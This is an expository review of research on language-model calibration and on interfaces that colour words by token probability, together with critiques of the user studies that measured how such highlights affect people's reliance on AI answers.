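A well-calibrated model can still make false statements. A model with no information about someone's birthday could give each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%. These probabilities would be well calibrated, but nearly every date it wrote would be wrong. Displaying the low probabilities would at least warn users that the date was likely to be wrong.

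Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that base models must hallucinate at a certain rate, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the proof to models that answer questions. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proportion of facts that appear once matters because it can be used to estimate how many facts are missing from the text, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The argument does not apply to facts that appear repeatedly, or to arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule.

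A model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know" whenever it was unsure, but it would then no longer match the distribution of its training text, which is what calibration means in this theorem. Post-training could teach models to answer this way, but common tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that grading, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average (0.1 points) than "I don't know".

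The paper proposes stating the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, the expected score for answering with confidence c is c − 9(1 − c), so a model gains by answering only when its confidence is above 90%.

A model can be confidently wrong when it repeats a misconception from its training text, but also when it can answer the same question correctly under another prompt. *HACK* (2025) examines the second kind of error. For each measure of certainty, it uses the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of these errors counted as certain, depending on the model, prompt and measure, and many right answers had low certainty.

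*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples from Llama and Gemma models in which the wrong answer had high probability and low semantic entropy. Drawing more answers from the same prompt would therefore not have exposed these errors either.

### Post-trained models in 2026

The effect of post-training persists in newer models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In the table, "chat" means the post-trained model with its normal chat format.

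| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | ECE, base | ECE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Accuracy rose in every pair, and so did the calibration error. The most extreme case is Gemma 3 4B, whose error of 0.42 equals the share of questions it got wrong, as would happen if a model gave every chosen answer a probability of nearly 100%. (The paper describes scoring all four options, but the values fit a calculation that uses only the chosen answers.) Most of the increase in error remained when the researchers ran the post-trained models without the chat format. On average, post-training itself added 13.1 percentage points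 to the error, and the chat format added 2.7.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) blames development priorities: training improves what developers measure, and they generally don't measure calibration.

Müller and colleagues studied up to 20 openly downloadable models and found that many post-trained ones, though not Mistral's chat models, put almost all the probability on one option for nearly every question. The researchers call this polarisation and argue that polarised scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, so adjusting the temperature afterwards cannot help. This conflicts with the 2024 finding that post-training leaves the ranking largely intact.

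Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Müller and colleagues relied mainly on calibration plots, which group answers into bins. The ten answers in the earlier example would all fall into one bin, which would hide their nearly perfect order. Checking whether a polarised model still ranks its answers well therefore requires measuring AUROC for that model. Müller and colleagues also point out that ECE can look good by accident. If nearly all scores are close to 80% and the model happens to be right 80% of the time, ECE is close to 0, but the scores don't help users tell which answers are right.

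Newer results on verbalised confidence also conflict with those of Tian and colleagues. Müller and colleagues found that the confidence chat models stated did not correlate with accuracy, while agreement among ten sampled answers was well calibrated. In 2023, Tian and colleagues had found that a similar measure, the conditional probability of an answer, did worse than stated confidence. The newer tests used different models and long scientific answers, and either change could have reversed the result.

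Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found large errors in stated percentages, between 0.41 and 0.71 for chat models. But they asked about each of the four options separately, and three of the four are wrong, so a model that rates every option as likely scores very badly. Both studies tested openly downloadable models, so their results don't show whether the best current commercial models can state their confidence well.

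### After a long chain of reasoning

In reasoning models, as in the ELI5 lamp example, the final answer usually repeats a choice the model has already written down. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a planned analysis of token probabilities that ran into this problem. Once the reasoning contained a phrase such as "therefore the answer should be: C", the probability of the final letter was heavily biased.

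In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), confidence scores computed from logprobs during reasoning correlated only weakly with correctness (rank correlation 0.17). Most scores were above 0.8 whether the answer was right or wrong. Calibration error also grew with each step, but this is hard to interpret because early steps could be checked only by whether the final answer was right.

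In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) let each model reason about a multiple-choice question, then added "So, the answer is" and recorded the probability of each option. Their five datasets contain 21,500 questions in mathematics, science and reading comprehension. The table shows the six reasoning models. The two R1 models are Llama and Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

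| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 62.7% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| R1 Llama | 62.0% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 | 75.9% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Nemotron | 51.0% | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Phi-4 | 79.5% | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| GPT-oss | 78.3% | 0.19 | 0.53 |

All six were overconfident. An overconfident model's average confidence roughly equals its accuracy plus ECE, which gives about 97% for GPT-oss and 87% for R1 Llama. The AUROC values are a more serious problem, because rescaling can't fix a poor ranking. Given one right and one wrong answer from GPT-oss, picked at random, the right one would have the higher score only 53% of the time. For R1 Qwen, the score was no better than chance.

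These results partly contradict those of Müller and colleagues, who found that reasoning models differ by developer. GPT-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early, and their final probabilities were polarised. The reasoning of the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models covered several options, and their probabilities stayed spread out. These models were calibrated about as well as base models, or better.

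The two studies' results agree for GPT-oss, and R1 Llama was the least confident of Ozaki and colleagues' six models, but R1 Qwen does not fit the pattern. The questions and prompts differed between the studies, and the added phrase "So, the answer is" may have pushed models towards a firm choice. The Magistral result is also less certain than the others because that model often failed to finish its reasoning, and the researchers then cut it off and added an instruction to answer.

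### Superficial cues

Ozaki and colleagues used a regression to predict a model's confidence in its final answer from counts of words and short phrases in its reasoning. In R1 Qwen, the phrases that went with higher confidence included "looking", "option", "maybe" and "perhaps". Phrases about checking, such as "let check" and "double check", went with lower confidence. The phrases most strongly linked to higher confidence had little or no weight in a separate regression that predicted whether the answer was right. Confidence seems to depend partly on the style of the reasoning, and a reader might well take "perhaps" as a sign of doubt when it went with a higher score.

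To test whether the phrases caused the overconfidence, Ozaki and colleagues told each model to avoid its five strongest positive ones. Nemotron's ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.33, and its accuracy rose slightly. R1 Llama's ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.08, but its accuracy fell from 62% to 25%, contrary to the paper's claim that the method does not reduce performance. They also told the models to use the phrases. This should have made calibration worse if the phrases cause overconfidence, but the ECE fell in five of the nine models tested. The instructions probably changed the reasoning in other ways, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the phrases themselves cause overconfidence.

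Models also report higher confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked for a confidence percentage. The chat transcript attributed the same answer either to the model or to the user. Reported confidence was on average 18 points higher when the transcript attributed the answer to the model. This bias affects the confidence a model reports when asked, so it is a weakness of verbalised confidence more than of the probabilities in a display.

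### What a score near 1 or near 0 tells a reader

A score near 1 means that the model would almost always write this token after this prefix. When a base model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning, a high score is good evidence that the answer is right. For a post-trained model, readers also need to know how often that model is right at such scores on similar questions, as the accuracy gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 at a score of 0.96 shows. After a long chain of reasoning, a high score on the answer mostly shows that the answer matches the reasoning. In free text, a token that completes an invented name may also have a high score.

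A score near 0 means that the model would usually have written something else at that point. In free text, the alternative may be another wording or another true statement, so a low score on a name or a date is a reason to check it but not to reject it. In a multiple-choice test, a score near 0 from a well-calibrated base model suggests that the option is wrong. The same score from a polarised model is much weaker evidence. Gemma 3 4B gave almost all the probability to its chosen letter but was wrong on about four questions in ten, so the right letter must have had a probability near 0 on most of the questions it got wrong.

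## How does a display turn probabilities into coloured words?

Designers who turn token probabilities into coloured words must decide which tokens to score, how to combine the probabilities of a word's tokens, where to set the threshold for colouring a word, and which colours to use. In some experiments, researchers also corrected the colours by hand. Each of these decisions can change which words look doubtful, even if the model and its answer stay the same.

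### Which numbers go in

Software can report token probabilities from before or after the temperature adjustment. Since version V1, vLLM, a program for running openly downloadable models, has reported the unadjusted ones by default. Operators can switch it to the adjusted values, which also reflect top-k and top-p, two settings that discard improbable candidates before the draw. The choice can change a word's colour. Suppose again that three candidates have probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%, and that a display shows words in red at 50% or less and green above that. The first candidate is red if the display uses unadjusted values, but green if it uses values adjusted for a temperature of 0.5, which raises the candidate's probability to 55%.

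For OpenAI's models the evidence is indirect. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a tutorial for developers, sets the temperature to 0, as the ELI5 example did, and the probabilities that come back are still graded, so they too must be unadjusted. When GPT-4o mini had to complete the sentence "My least favorite TV", it gave "show" 56% and "My" 44%. (The token "My" would have started the sentence again from the beginning, so the uncertainty was about whether to repeat the user's words.)

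The tutorial does not cover other temperatures, which leaves a small doubt about whether one of the main experiments used probabilities adjusted for temperature. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) ran Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, at a temperature of 0.5 and highlighted every token with a probability below 0.694. If Codex returned adjusted values, this threshold corresponded to an unadjusted probability of about 0.60 for a token with only one competitor.

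Designers also choose which parts of an answer to colour and which tokens to base the colours on. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had people compare cars using GPT-3, and coloured only the numerical measurements in its answers, such as a car's length. They based each measurement's colour on the probability of a single token, using "47" for "47.2" and "248" for "0.248". If a model gave "47" a probability of 90% and the "2" after the decimal point only 30%, the whole figure would still be coloured as high-confidence. This shortcut is reasonable for comparing cars, but it would be risky for a drug dose.

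Other displays cover nearly all of the text. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed people GPT-4o mini's answers to medical questions. They removed punctuation and formatting symbols but scored every word. LLM-FACETS, the auditing tool by Lucas and colleagues, colours every token.

### Joining the pieces of a word

If a word consists of several tokens, a display can colour each token separately or give the whole word one score. There are at least three ways to compute that score, and their results can differ widely. The table shows the resulting uncertainty (1 minus the combined probability) for three invented words. The first word uses the token probabilities from the false surname "Shuttleworth".

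| Probabilities of the pieces | From the mean logprob | From the product | From the least likely piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.05, then five at 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

Villavicencio and colleagues use the mean, so that long words do not look doubtful merely because they have many pieces. But the mean also dilutes a low probability on the first piece, more so in longer words. At a threshold of 0.5, it would mark the three-piece name and leave the six-piece name plain, although their first pieces were equally unlikely. Rare names tend to split into many pieces, so the mean is weakest on a kind of word that readers may well need to check. The product has the opposite fault, as the last row shows. The probability of the least likely piece gives a sensible score in all three cases, though it does not show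 how many other pieces were doubtful.

The product looks like the exact probability of the word, but Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, show that for GPT models and many others it is not. In these models a token that begins a word carries the space before it, and nothing marks the end of the word. Suppose a model gives the token "car" a probability of 0.30, and after "car" there is a 60% chance that a new word begins and a 40% chance that the word continues, for example as "carpet". The probability of the word "car" is then 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. (The full correction also divides by the probability that a new word could begin before "car", which is 1 here.)

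Without this correction, the 0.30 for "car" includes the probability of "carpet", which is then counted again as a separate word. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that the probabilities of all possible words can therefore add up to more than 1. The practical effect may be small, since Pimentel and Meister repeated two linguistic analyses with corrected values and found that the measurements changed but the conclusions did not. None of the displays discussed here applies the correction, but the choice between mean and product affects word colours far more.

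### Thresholds and colours

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) coloured GPT-4o's advice on logic questions from a law school admission test and on estimates of the number of beans in a jar. They stated their two thresholds as log probabilities, but the table converts all the published rules to probabilities.

| Study or tool | What gets a score | Published rule | As a probability |
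|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Numerical measurements only | Red at 50% or less; in one version, green above | Red at 0.50 or less |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Every token of the code | Highlight below 0.694 | Highlight below 0.694 |
| Bo and colleagues | Every token, then manual adjustment | Pink below a logprob of −0.5, red below −1 | Pink from 0.37 to 0.61, red below 0.37 |
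| Villavicencio and colleagues | Every word, without punctuation | Uncertainty = 1 − exp(mean logprob), with a threshold the user can move | At a threshold of 0.4, highlight below 0.60 |
| LLM-FACETS | Every token | Five tiers cut at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 | Dark green from 0.8, light green from 0.6, yellow from 0.4, orange from 0.2, red below |

Vasconcelos and colleagues' rule would highlight a one-token word with a probability of 0.55, Bo and colleagues' rule would make it pink, and LLM-FACETS would make it yellow. Villavicencio and colleagues would give it an uncertainty of 0.45 and a medium shade of red. Spatharioti and colleagues would show it in green if it was part of a measurement.

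The rules also disagree about the answer "It opened in 1932", where "It" had a probability of 0.60, "in" 0.50 and the year 0.90. Bo and colleagues' rule and Vasconcelos and colleagues' rule would both mark "It" and "in". LLM-FACETS would colour "in" yellow and the rest green. Spatharioti and colleagues' rule, if it covered years, would colour "1932" green and leave the other words uncoloured. Only this last display would direct the reader to the fact in the sentence, and it would do so because of which tokens it colours, since its threshold has no better basis than the others.

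Vasconcelos and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.694 because it highlighted 205 characters, about as many as the 203 in a second set of highlights they wanted to compare. A software bug left two tokens plain that should have been highlighted and highlighted three that should have been plain. Four of these five tokens were within 0.007 of the threshold, so a tiny change in the threshold could have moved them across it. Bo and colleagues chose their thresholds to mark uncertain text without overwhelming the reader. Neither group chose its thresholds using data on how often words at a given probability are wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues left the choice to the reader, who could also see a word's exact score by pointing at it.

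A fixed threshold doesn't mean the same thing for every model either. Lucas and colleagues warn that a low probability in GPT-4o is not equivalent to a low probability in a smaller open model. Post-training adds to the problem when it polarises a model's probabilities. The polarised model could produce an almost entirely green answer, while its base version could produce one with far more yellow and orange but no more errors.

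Green highlighting on probable words can look like approval, and marking only the improbable words avoids this. Spatharioti and colleagues tested a display with red and green and another with red alone. In LLM-FACETS, the last two pieces of "Shuttleworth" would be dark green. A highlighter in OpenAI's tutorial cycles through magenta, green, orange, red and blue to show where each token ends, regardless of its probability.

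### Highlights from other signals

Two of the research teams also built highlights that do not depend on low probability. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) worked with professional translators who corrected machine translations. The researchers ran the translation model ten times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and measured how much each token's logprob varied between runs. They then combined the tokens into words and highlighted the uncertain words at two levels of severity.

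This method highlights tokens whose probability varies between runs, so a token with a probability of 40% in every run stays plain, while one that moves between 10% and 90% gets a mark. A word that competes with a synonym therefore need not be highlighted if its probability is stable. Sarti and colleagues compared this method with others on texts that translators had already corrected, and its highlights matched the corrections better than those of models trained to find translation errors. The method requires control over the model's internals, so developers can't build it from the logprobs that a commercial provider returns.

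For comparison, the same team made highlights from human corrections. Three translators edited each text. A passage that two of them changed counted as a minor error, and one that all three changed counted as a major error. The main experiment also included a condition with highlights from an error-detection model and one with no highlights.

Vasconcelos and colleagues' second set of highlights also came from people's edits. Six programmers corrected each piece of code, and the display highlighted the tokens that at least four of them had changed. The researchers call this an edit model, but it covered only the three tasks in the experiment and could not score new code.

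The two sets covered almost the same number of characters but fell in very different places. In one task, Codex had added a superfluous "0" to every result. The edit model marked only that "0", while the probability rule marked correct keywords such as "class", "if" and "return". In another task, the probability rule missed the word "end", which is not a Python keyword, and marked the correct "def" at the start of the function. Low probabilities often fell at the start of a new structure or on newly introduced variable names. The probability rule also marked one real error in the third task, the misused function "fromkeys".

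### Corrections by hand

After applying their thresholds, Bo and colleagues extended the colour to the whole word wherever only part of it was coloured. For "Shuttleworth", this gives the same result as scoring the word by its least likely piece. They also removed the colour from articles such as "the" when these did not affect the meaning. Every page with advice included a reminder that red meant uncertain and pink slightly uncertain, but participants did not learn that the colours came from logprobs.

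Villavicencio and colleagues compared their word-level colours with two other displays of uncertainty for the same answers, one for the whole answer and one for each reasoning step. One author put the three versions of each answer side by side, the other two flagged answers whose versions clearly conflicted, and all three discussed the flagged cases until they agreed. They did not select answers based on how accurate the scores were, so overconfident errors could remain.

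These changes make sense in an experiment, because stray marks on "the" would distract from the question under study. But participants therefore saw a tidier display than an automatic tool would produce from the same probabilities. A commercial product would need software to do the tidying, with rules for deciding which words matter to the meaning.

### How many marked words are wrong?

Even a fairly good rule produces many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose an answer has 300 words, of which 6 are wrong, and a rule marks 60% of the wrong words and 10% of the right ones:

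| | Marked | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong words | 3.6 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Right words | 29.4 | 264.6 | 294 |
| Total | 33 | 267 | 300 |

Only 3.6 of the 33 marked words, or 11%, are wrong. That is still higher than the error rate of 2% for all words and 0.9% for unmarked ones. Someone with time to check 33 words would find many more errors by checking the marked ones than by choosing words at random. But a reader who assumes every marked word is wrong will be mistaken about eight times out of nine, and will miss an average of 2.4 errors in the unmarked words.

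A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more errors. If the rule marked 30% of the wrong words and 2% of the right ones, 23% of the marked words would be wrong, but it would miss 4.2 of the 6 errors. A looser threshold marks more words. In Berry's LLMbench example, about a quarter of the tokens were below the 70% line. If a display coloured a quarter of these 300 words, it would mark 75, and at most 8% of those would be wrong, because there are only six errors to catch.

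The share of marks that fall on errors depends heavily on how common errors are among the words the rule considers. Suppose the answer contains 20 measurements and 4 of them are wrong. The original rule would mark 2.4 wrong measurements and 1.6 right ones, so 60% of the marks would be on errors. This is a strong argument for Spatharioti and colleagues' decision to colour only measurements, at least where a designer knows in advance which words are important. However, such a display would never mark an error in an ordinary word, such as a missing "not".

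Lucas and colleagues claim that with LLM-FACETS, auditors who don't know the mathematics "can immediately identify when a model is 'guessing'", which is true if guessing means that the model had several plausible candidates for the next token. But an auditor wants to know whether the model was guessing at a fact, and has to read the alternatives for each coloured word to find out. This takes time and some knowledge of the subject, and with an error rate like the one above, most of the coloured words would turn out to be harmless.

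The paper's worked example doesn't support the stronger claim either. A developer suspects that a system for summarising legal documents adds unsupported statements. A separate check compares each statement with the source text and identifies the false one. The developer looks at the colours only after this check, and notices that the phrase has probabilities below 0.4. Used this way, the colours can confirm an error that another method has already found. An auditor who starts from the colours has to find the few wrong words among all the marked ones, which is much harder. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the tool with domain experts or compliance officers.

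## Do highlights help people judge factual answers and advice?

Three randomised experiments have measured how well people without specialist knowledge decide what to accept and what to check in a highlighted answer, with mixed results. When people compared cars, highlights doubled the share who chose correctly after the model had made a mistake. On logic questions, people shown highlights followed less of the model's advice, apparently including some of the good advice. On medical questions, people shown highlights agreed with the model slightly more often and were no more accurate.

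### What counts as appropriate reliance

Accepting a model's answer helps people when it is right and harms them when it is wrong, so the overall acceptance rate doesn't show how well they use the model. Researchers therefore measure overreliance (accepting wrong output) and underreliance (rejecting right output) separately. They call avoiding both appropriate reliance.

Bo and colleagues measured this in two stages. Participants answered a question on their own, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers left out every case in which the first answer already agreed with the advice, because such a case doesn't show whether the person relied on it. Each remaining case has one of four outcomes:

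| | Advice better than the first answer | Advice no better than the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows the advice | Positive LLM reliance (PL) | Negative LLM reliance (NL): overreliance |
| Person keeps the first answer | Negative self-reliance (NS): underreliance | Positive self-reliance (PS) |

From these counts they computed relative LLM reliance (RLR), relative self-reliance (RSR) and the appropriate reliance ratio (ARR):

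RLR = PL / (PL + NS)

RSR = PS / (PS + NL)

ARR = RLR / (1 − RSR)

RLR is the share of good advice people followed, and RSR is the share of bad advice they resisted. ARR is the share of good advice followed divided by the share of bad advice followed. If people follow 60% of the good advice and 40% of the bad, ARR is 1.5. A value of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often, as they would if they couldn't tell the two apart.

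People who follow 80% of good advice and 40% of bad advice have an ARR of 2, but so do people who follow 10% and 5% and so miss nearly all the helpful advice. The ratio is therefore meaningful only alongside RLR and RSR. In multiple-choice questions, a person who switches from one wrong option to another also counts as overreliant, although their accuracy doesn't change. Participants' first answers to the logic questions were wrong 64% of the time, so overreliance could fall considerably with little effect on their scores.

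### When the red text marks the error

Spatharioti and colleagues recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to imagine that they ran a delivery service. For each of three pairs of SUVs, participants had to choose the one with more cargo space relative to its length, looking up the measurements with a search tool built on GPT-3. A control group saw plain text, a second group saw low-probability measurements in red and the others in green, and a third saw the red but no green.

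The researchers set up the tool to make its mistake on the third pair. A hidden prompt gave GPT-3 the true measurements for every query except the first one about that pair. Its answers about the first two pairs were therefore mostly right and had high probabilities. For the first query about the third pair, GPT-3 had to rely on its training, and its answer often contained a wrong figure with a low probability. It typically reported the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made a large car seem very small inside.

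On this third pair, 26% of the control group chose the right car, compared with 58% of those who saw red and green and 53% of those who saw red alone. Both gains are statistically significant but imprecise, because each group had about 40 people. The published test statistics imply 95% confidence intervals for the gains of about 11 to 53 percentage points for red and green and about 5 to 49 for red alone. On the first two pairs, all three groups were about equally accurate.

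The gain came mainly from people checking the answers. Of the 19 people in the control group who asked for the full comparison in their first query, only 2 asked a useful follow-up question on the third pair, the same number as on the second. In the two highlighted groups together, 5 of the 24 people who began this way asked one on the second pair, and 15 of 31 did on the third. The highlighted groups took more time, but they did most of their extra checking on the third pair, where there was an error to find.

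In an earlier experiment by the same team, which used GPT-3.5 without highlights, no participant asked again about a measurement after receiving a wrong value, even though the stated cargo space was implausibly small for an SUV. Red highlighting apparently made people question numbers they would otherwise have accepted, but more than four in ten people who saw highlights still chose the wrong car.

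This design tests how people respond to a good signal. The error usually appeared in red, the correct figures mostly did not, and a second query gave GPT-3 the true measurements again. In ordinary use, the colours are less reliable, and a model may repeat its mistake when asked again. Spatharioti and colleagues' results therefore show that people can use a reliable warning when checking is easy, but they don't show how often token probabilities provide one. The experiment also had only one planned error, always in the last task, and participants earned no bonus for choosing well.

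### Less reliance on good and bad advice

Bo and colleagues gave a harder task to 400 crowdworkers, 397 of whom passed the attention checks. Each person answered two logic questions with five options each and estimated the contents of two jars, and could earn a small bonus for right answers. One group saw plain advice, a second saw the same advice with red and pink highlights, and a third saw plain advice followed by a reminder to verify it. A fourth group saw the advice without its final answer, so they had to work it out themselves.

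By design, the advice on the logic questions was right half the time. The table shows how people responded when the advice differed from their first answer.

| Advice on logic questions | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With highlights | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

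With highlights, the share of bad advice that people followed fell by 18 points (p = 0.01), and the share of good advice fell by 14 points (p = 0.1). Only the first drop was significant, but the second is large enough that it could be real. The gap between the two shares grew only from 10 to 14 points, so people seem to have become warier in general and only slightly better at telling good advice from bad. Only the reminder to verify significantly raised ARR, and it widened the gap to 27 points.

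The effect of general wariness depends on how often the advice is good. If half the advice were good, people who saw highlights would handle 57% of it correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw plain text. If 90% were good and people responded at the same rates, highlights would lower the figure from 64% to 53%. Highlights could therefore help slightly with an unreliable model and do harm with a reliable one, although people might learn to trust a reliable model more.

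Accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between the groups. Overall, participants got 36.0% right on their own and 46.1% right after the advice. They would have gotten half right by always following the advice, and 62.1% by always choosing correctly between the advice and their first answer.

For the jars, the researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

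If someone first guesses 400 beans, reads advice of 800 and settles on 500, the weight given to the advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The researchers repeated the analysis with three definitions of reliance, from any movement towards the advice to almost complete adoption. Highlights did not significantly reduce overreliance under any of them. But under the strictest definition, people followed 30% of good advice with highlights, compared with 47% without them (p = 0.02). The colours seem to have made people hesitate to adopt a number in full, even when it would have improved their estimate.

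People also rated the highlighted advice lower than plain advice for accuracy, helpfulness and how confident it made them, and they spent longer on it. The highlights were meant to help people judge their own certainty, but on the logic questions, people's confidence in their own answers rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones.

### How the wrong advice was made

The meaning of these results depends on what the colours marked. Bo and colleagues recorded the logprobs when GPT-4o wrote the advice, and produced both right and wrong advice for every logic question. They acknowledge manipulating the recommendations artificially but don't describe the prompts or edits that made the advice wrong.

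They may have told GPT-4o which option to defend. The letter of that option would then have been almost certain, because it was already in the prefix, and the remaining probabilities would have reflected how to phrase the argument. Or they may have changed the recommendation afterwards, in which case some of the logprobs belonged to words that participants never saw. Both are inferences, but in either case the colours would indicate an error less reliably than in an answer the model had reached by itself.

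Many mistakes in this kind of advice also have no obvious word to colour. In one logic question, theory predicted that a 1987 supernova would leave a neutron star, but astronomers had found none. Participants had to choose the fact that best supported the conclusion that the theory was wrong. The best answer was that the same kind of instruments had found neutron stars much farther away. In a sample of the wrong advice, the answer given was instead that astronomers had watched this supernova in progress, with a fluent argument for it. Each word fits its context, and the mistake is in the reasoning that connects them.

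In one sample of the advice about the jars, the model estimated 887 chickpeas where there were 403. It divided the volume of the jar by the volume of one chickpea without allowing for the air between chickpeas. Highlights can't mark this omission because they can only colour text that the model wrote.

This experiment therefore probably tested a weak signal, unlike the strong one in the car experiment. Its highlights still resemble what a developer would get by applying a simple threshold to a long piece of reasoning, except that the researchers tidied the colours by hand.

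### More agreement without more accuracy

Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether deep vein thrombosis is a common side effect of the contraceptive pill Ocella. The recruitment rules required experience with language models and a university degree, and none of the participants worked in medicine. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. Before deciding, they could open the links in an answer or use a Google search panel beside it.

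The experiment had four groups of 48 people, one of which saw no uncertainty information. The group with word-level colours agreed with the model on 73.0% of the questions, compared with 67.4% without colours, a difference of less than half a question per person over eight questions. The result is close to the threshold for statistical significance, and the experiment compared at least ten outcomes across the groups, so another experiment might well not repeat it.

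Accuracy was 64.8% with the colours and 65.7% without them, which is no meaningful difference. Agreement can rise without a gain in accuracy because half of the model's answers were wrong. Each extra right answer that people accept raises accuracy, and each extra wrong answer lowers it by the same amount. The paper gives two sets of figures for this, one in its running text and one in a table:

| Source of the figures | Right answers accepted, plain → coloured | Wrong answers accepted, plain → coloured |
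|---|---|---|
| Running text | 82.7% → 88.6% | 51.7% → 57.3% |
| Table | 82.0% → 88.1% | 47.2% → 58.3% |

In the running text, acceptance of right and wrong answers rises by nearly the same amount, so the effects on accuracy cancel. In the table, acceptance of wrong answers rises almost twice as much, which would lower accuracy by about 2.5 points. The text's figures fit the overall agreement rate of 67.4% better, so the main result is probably based on them. Neither set suggests that the colours helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

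The other two groups saw scores that the model stated itself. One display showed a single uncertainty percentage in a red bar under the answer. The other was a diagram connecting the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. Agreement in both groups was about the same as without a display, but people became less confident in their own answers. People with the diagram searched the web less often, on 24.7% of questions compared with 34.2%. They also opened fewer links, but the paper's figures for links are inconsistent, so the size of the drop is unclear.

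Villavicencio and colleagues attribute these differences to granularity, meaning how finely a display divides the uncertainty. But the displays also differed in how they looked and where their scores came from. The diagram may have discouraged searching because it presented arguments on both sides, whatever the percentages were. The comparison between coloured words and plain text is clearer because both used the same passage.

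The results for single percentages also suggest that a better signal may not be enough. The model's stated uncertainties were 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% for its four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% for three of its four right ones. Although the score was generally higher for wrong answers, people who saw it were right only 61.7% of the time. That was the lowest accuracy of the four groups, but the differences were not significant.

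Some participants used the coloured words as an "attention guide" that showed where to check, while others called them "visual noise" that made the text harder to read. One person wanted to double-check when many words were red. Across the displays, some people didn't understand where the scores came from, and others noticed that the model's certainty did not always match the quality of its answers.

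Many participants, including some who saw no uncertainty information, said they checked answers because they already knew that AI systems make mistakes. A warning could therefore change their behaviour less than it changed the car buyers'. Checking did not guarantee correct answers. One participant who reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident got half the questions right.

### Does colour itself reassure people?

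A display intended as a warning might make an answer look more carefully prepared. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to suspect this, although it tested a different kind of colouring. The model repeats the question with its key facts marked, then marks the phrases in its answer that use those facts. The interface gives matching phrases the same colour, so the colours show which parts of the answer refer to the question, not how confident the model is.

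In one experiment, 63 students each judged whether ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions were right, with at most two minutes per answer. Some saw the answers with colours, and the others saw the same answers without them. The students recognised 84.5% of right answers as right with the colours and 78.8% without them. But they recognised only 54.8% of wrong answers as wrong with the colours, compared with 72.2% without them. They also decided faster with the colours, in 47 seconds instead of 62.

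The results varied widely between students. If the published spreads are standard deviations across participants and the two groups were about the same size, the drop on wrong answers is about 2.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Under the same assumptions, the improvement on right answers is less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

As with wariness, the harm from this reassurance depends on how often the model is wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the students would judge 69.7% correctly with colours and 75.5% without them. If 90% of the answers were right, they would judge 81.5% correctly with colours and 78.2% without. Even then, students with colours would be worse at noticing the errors, which matters most when a single mistake has serious consequences.

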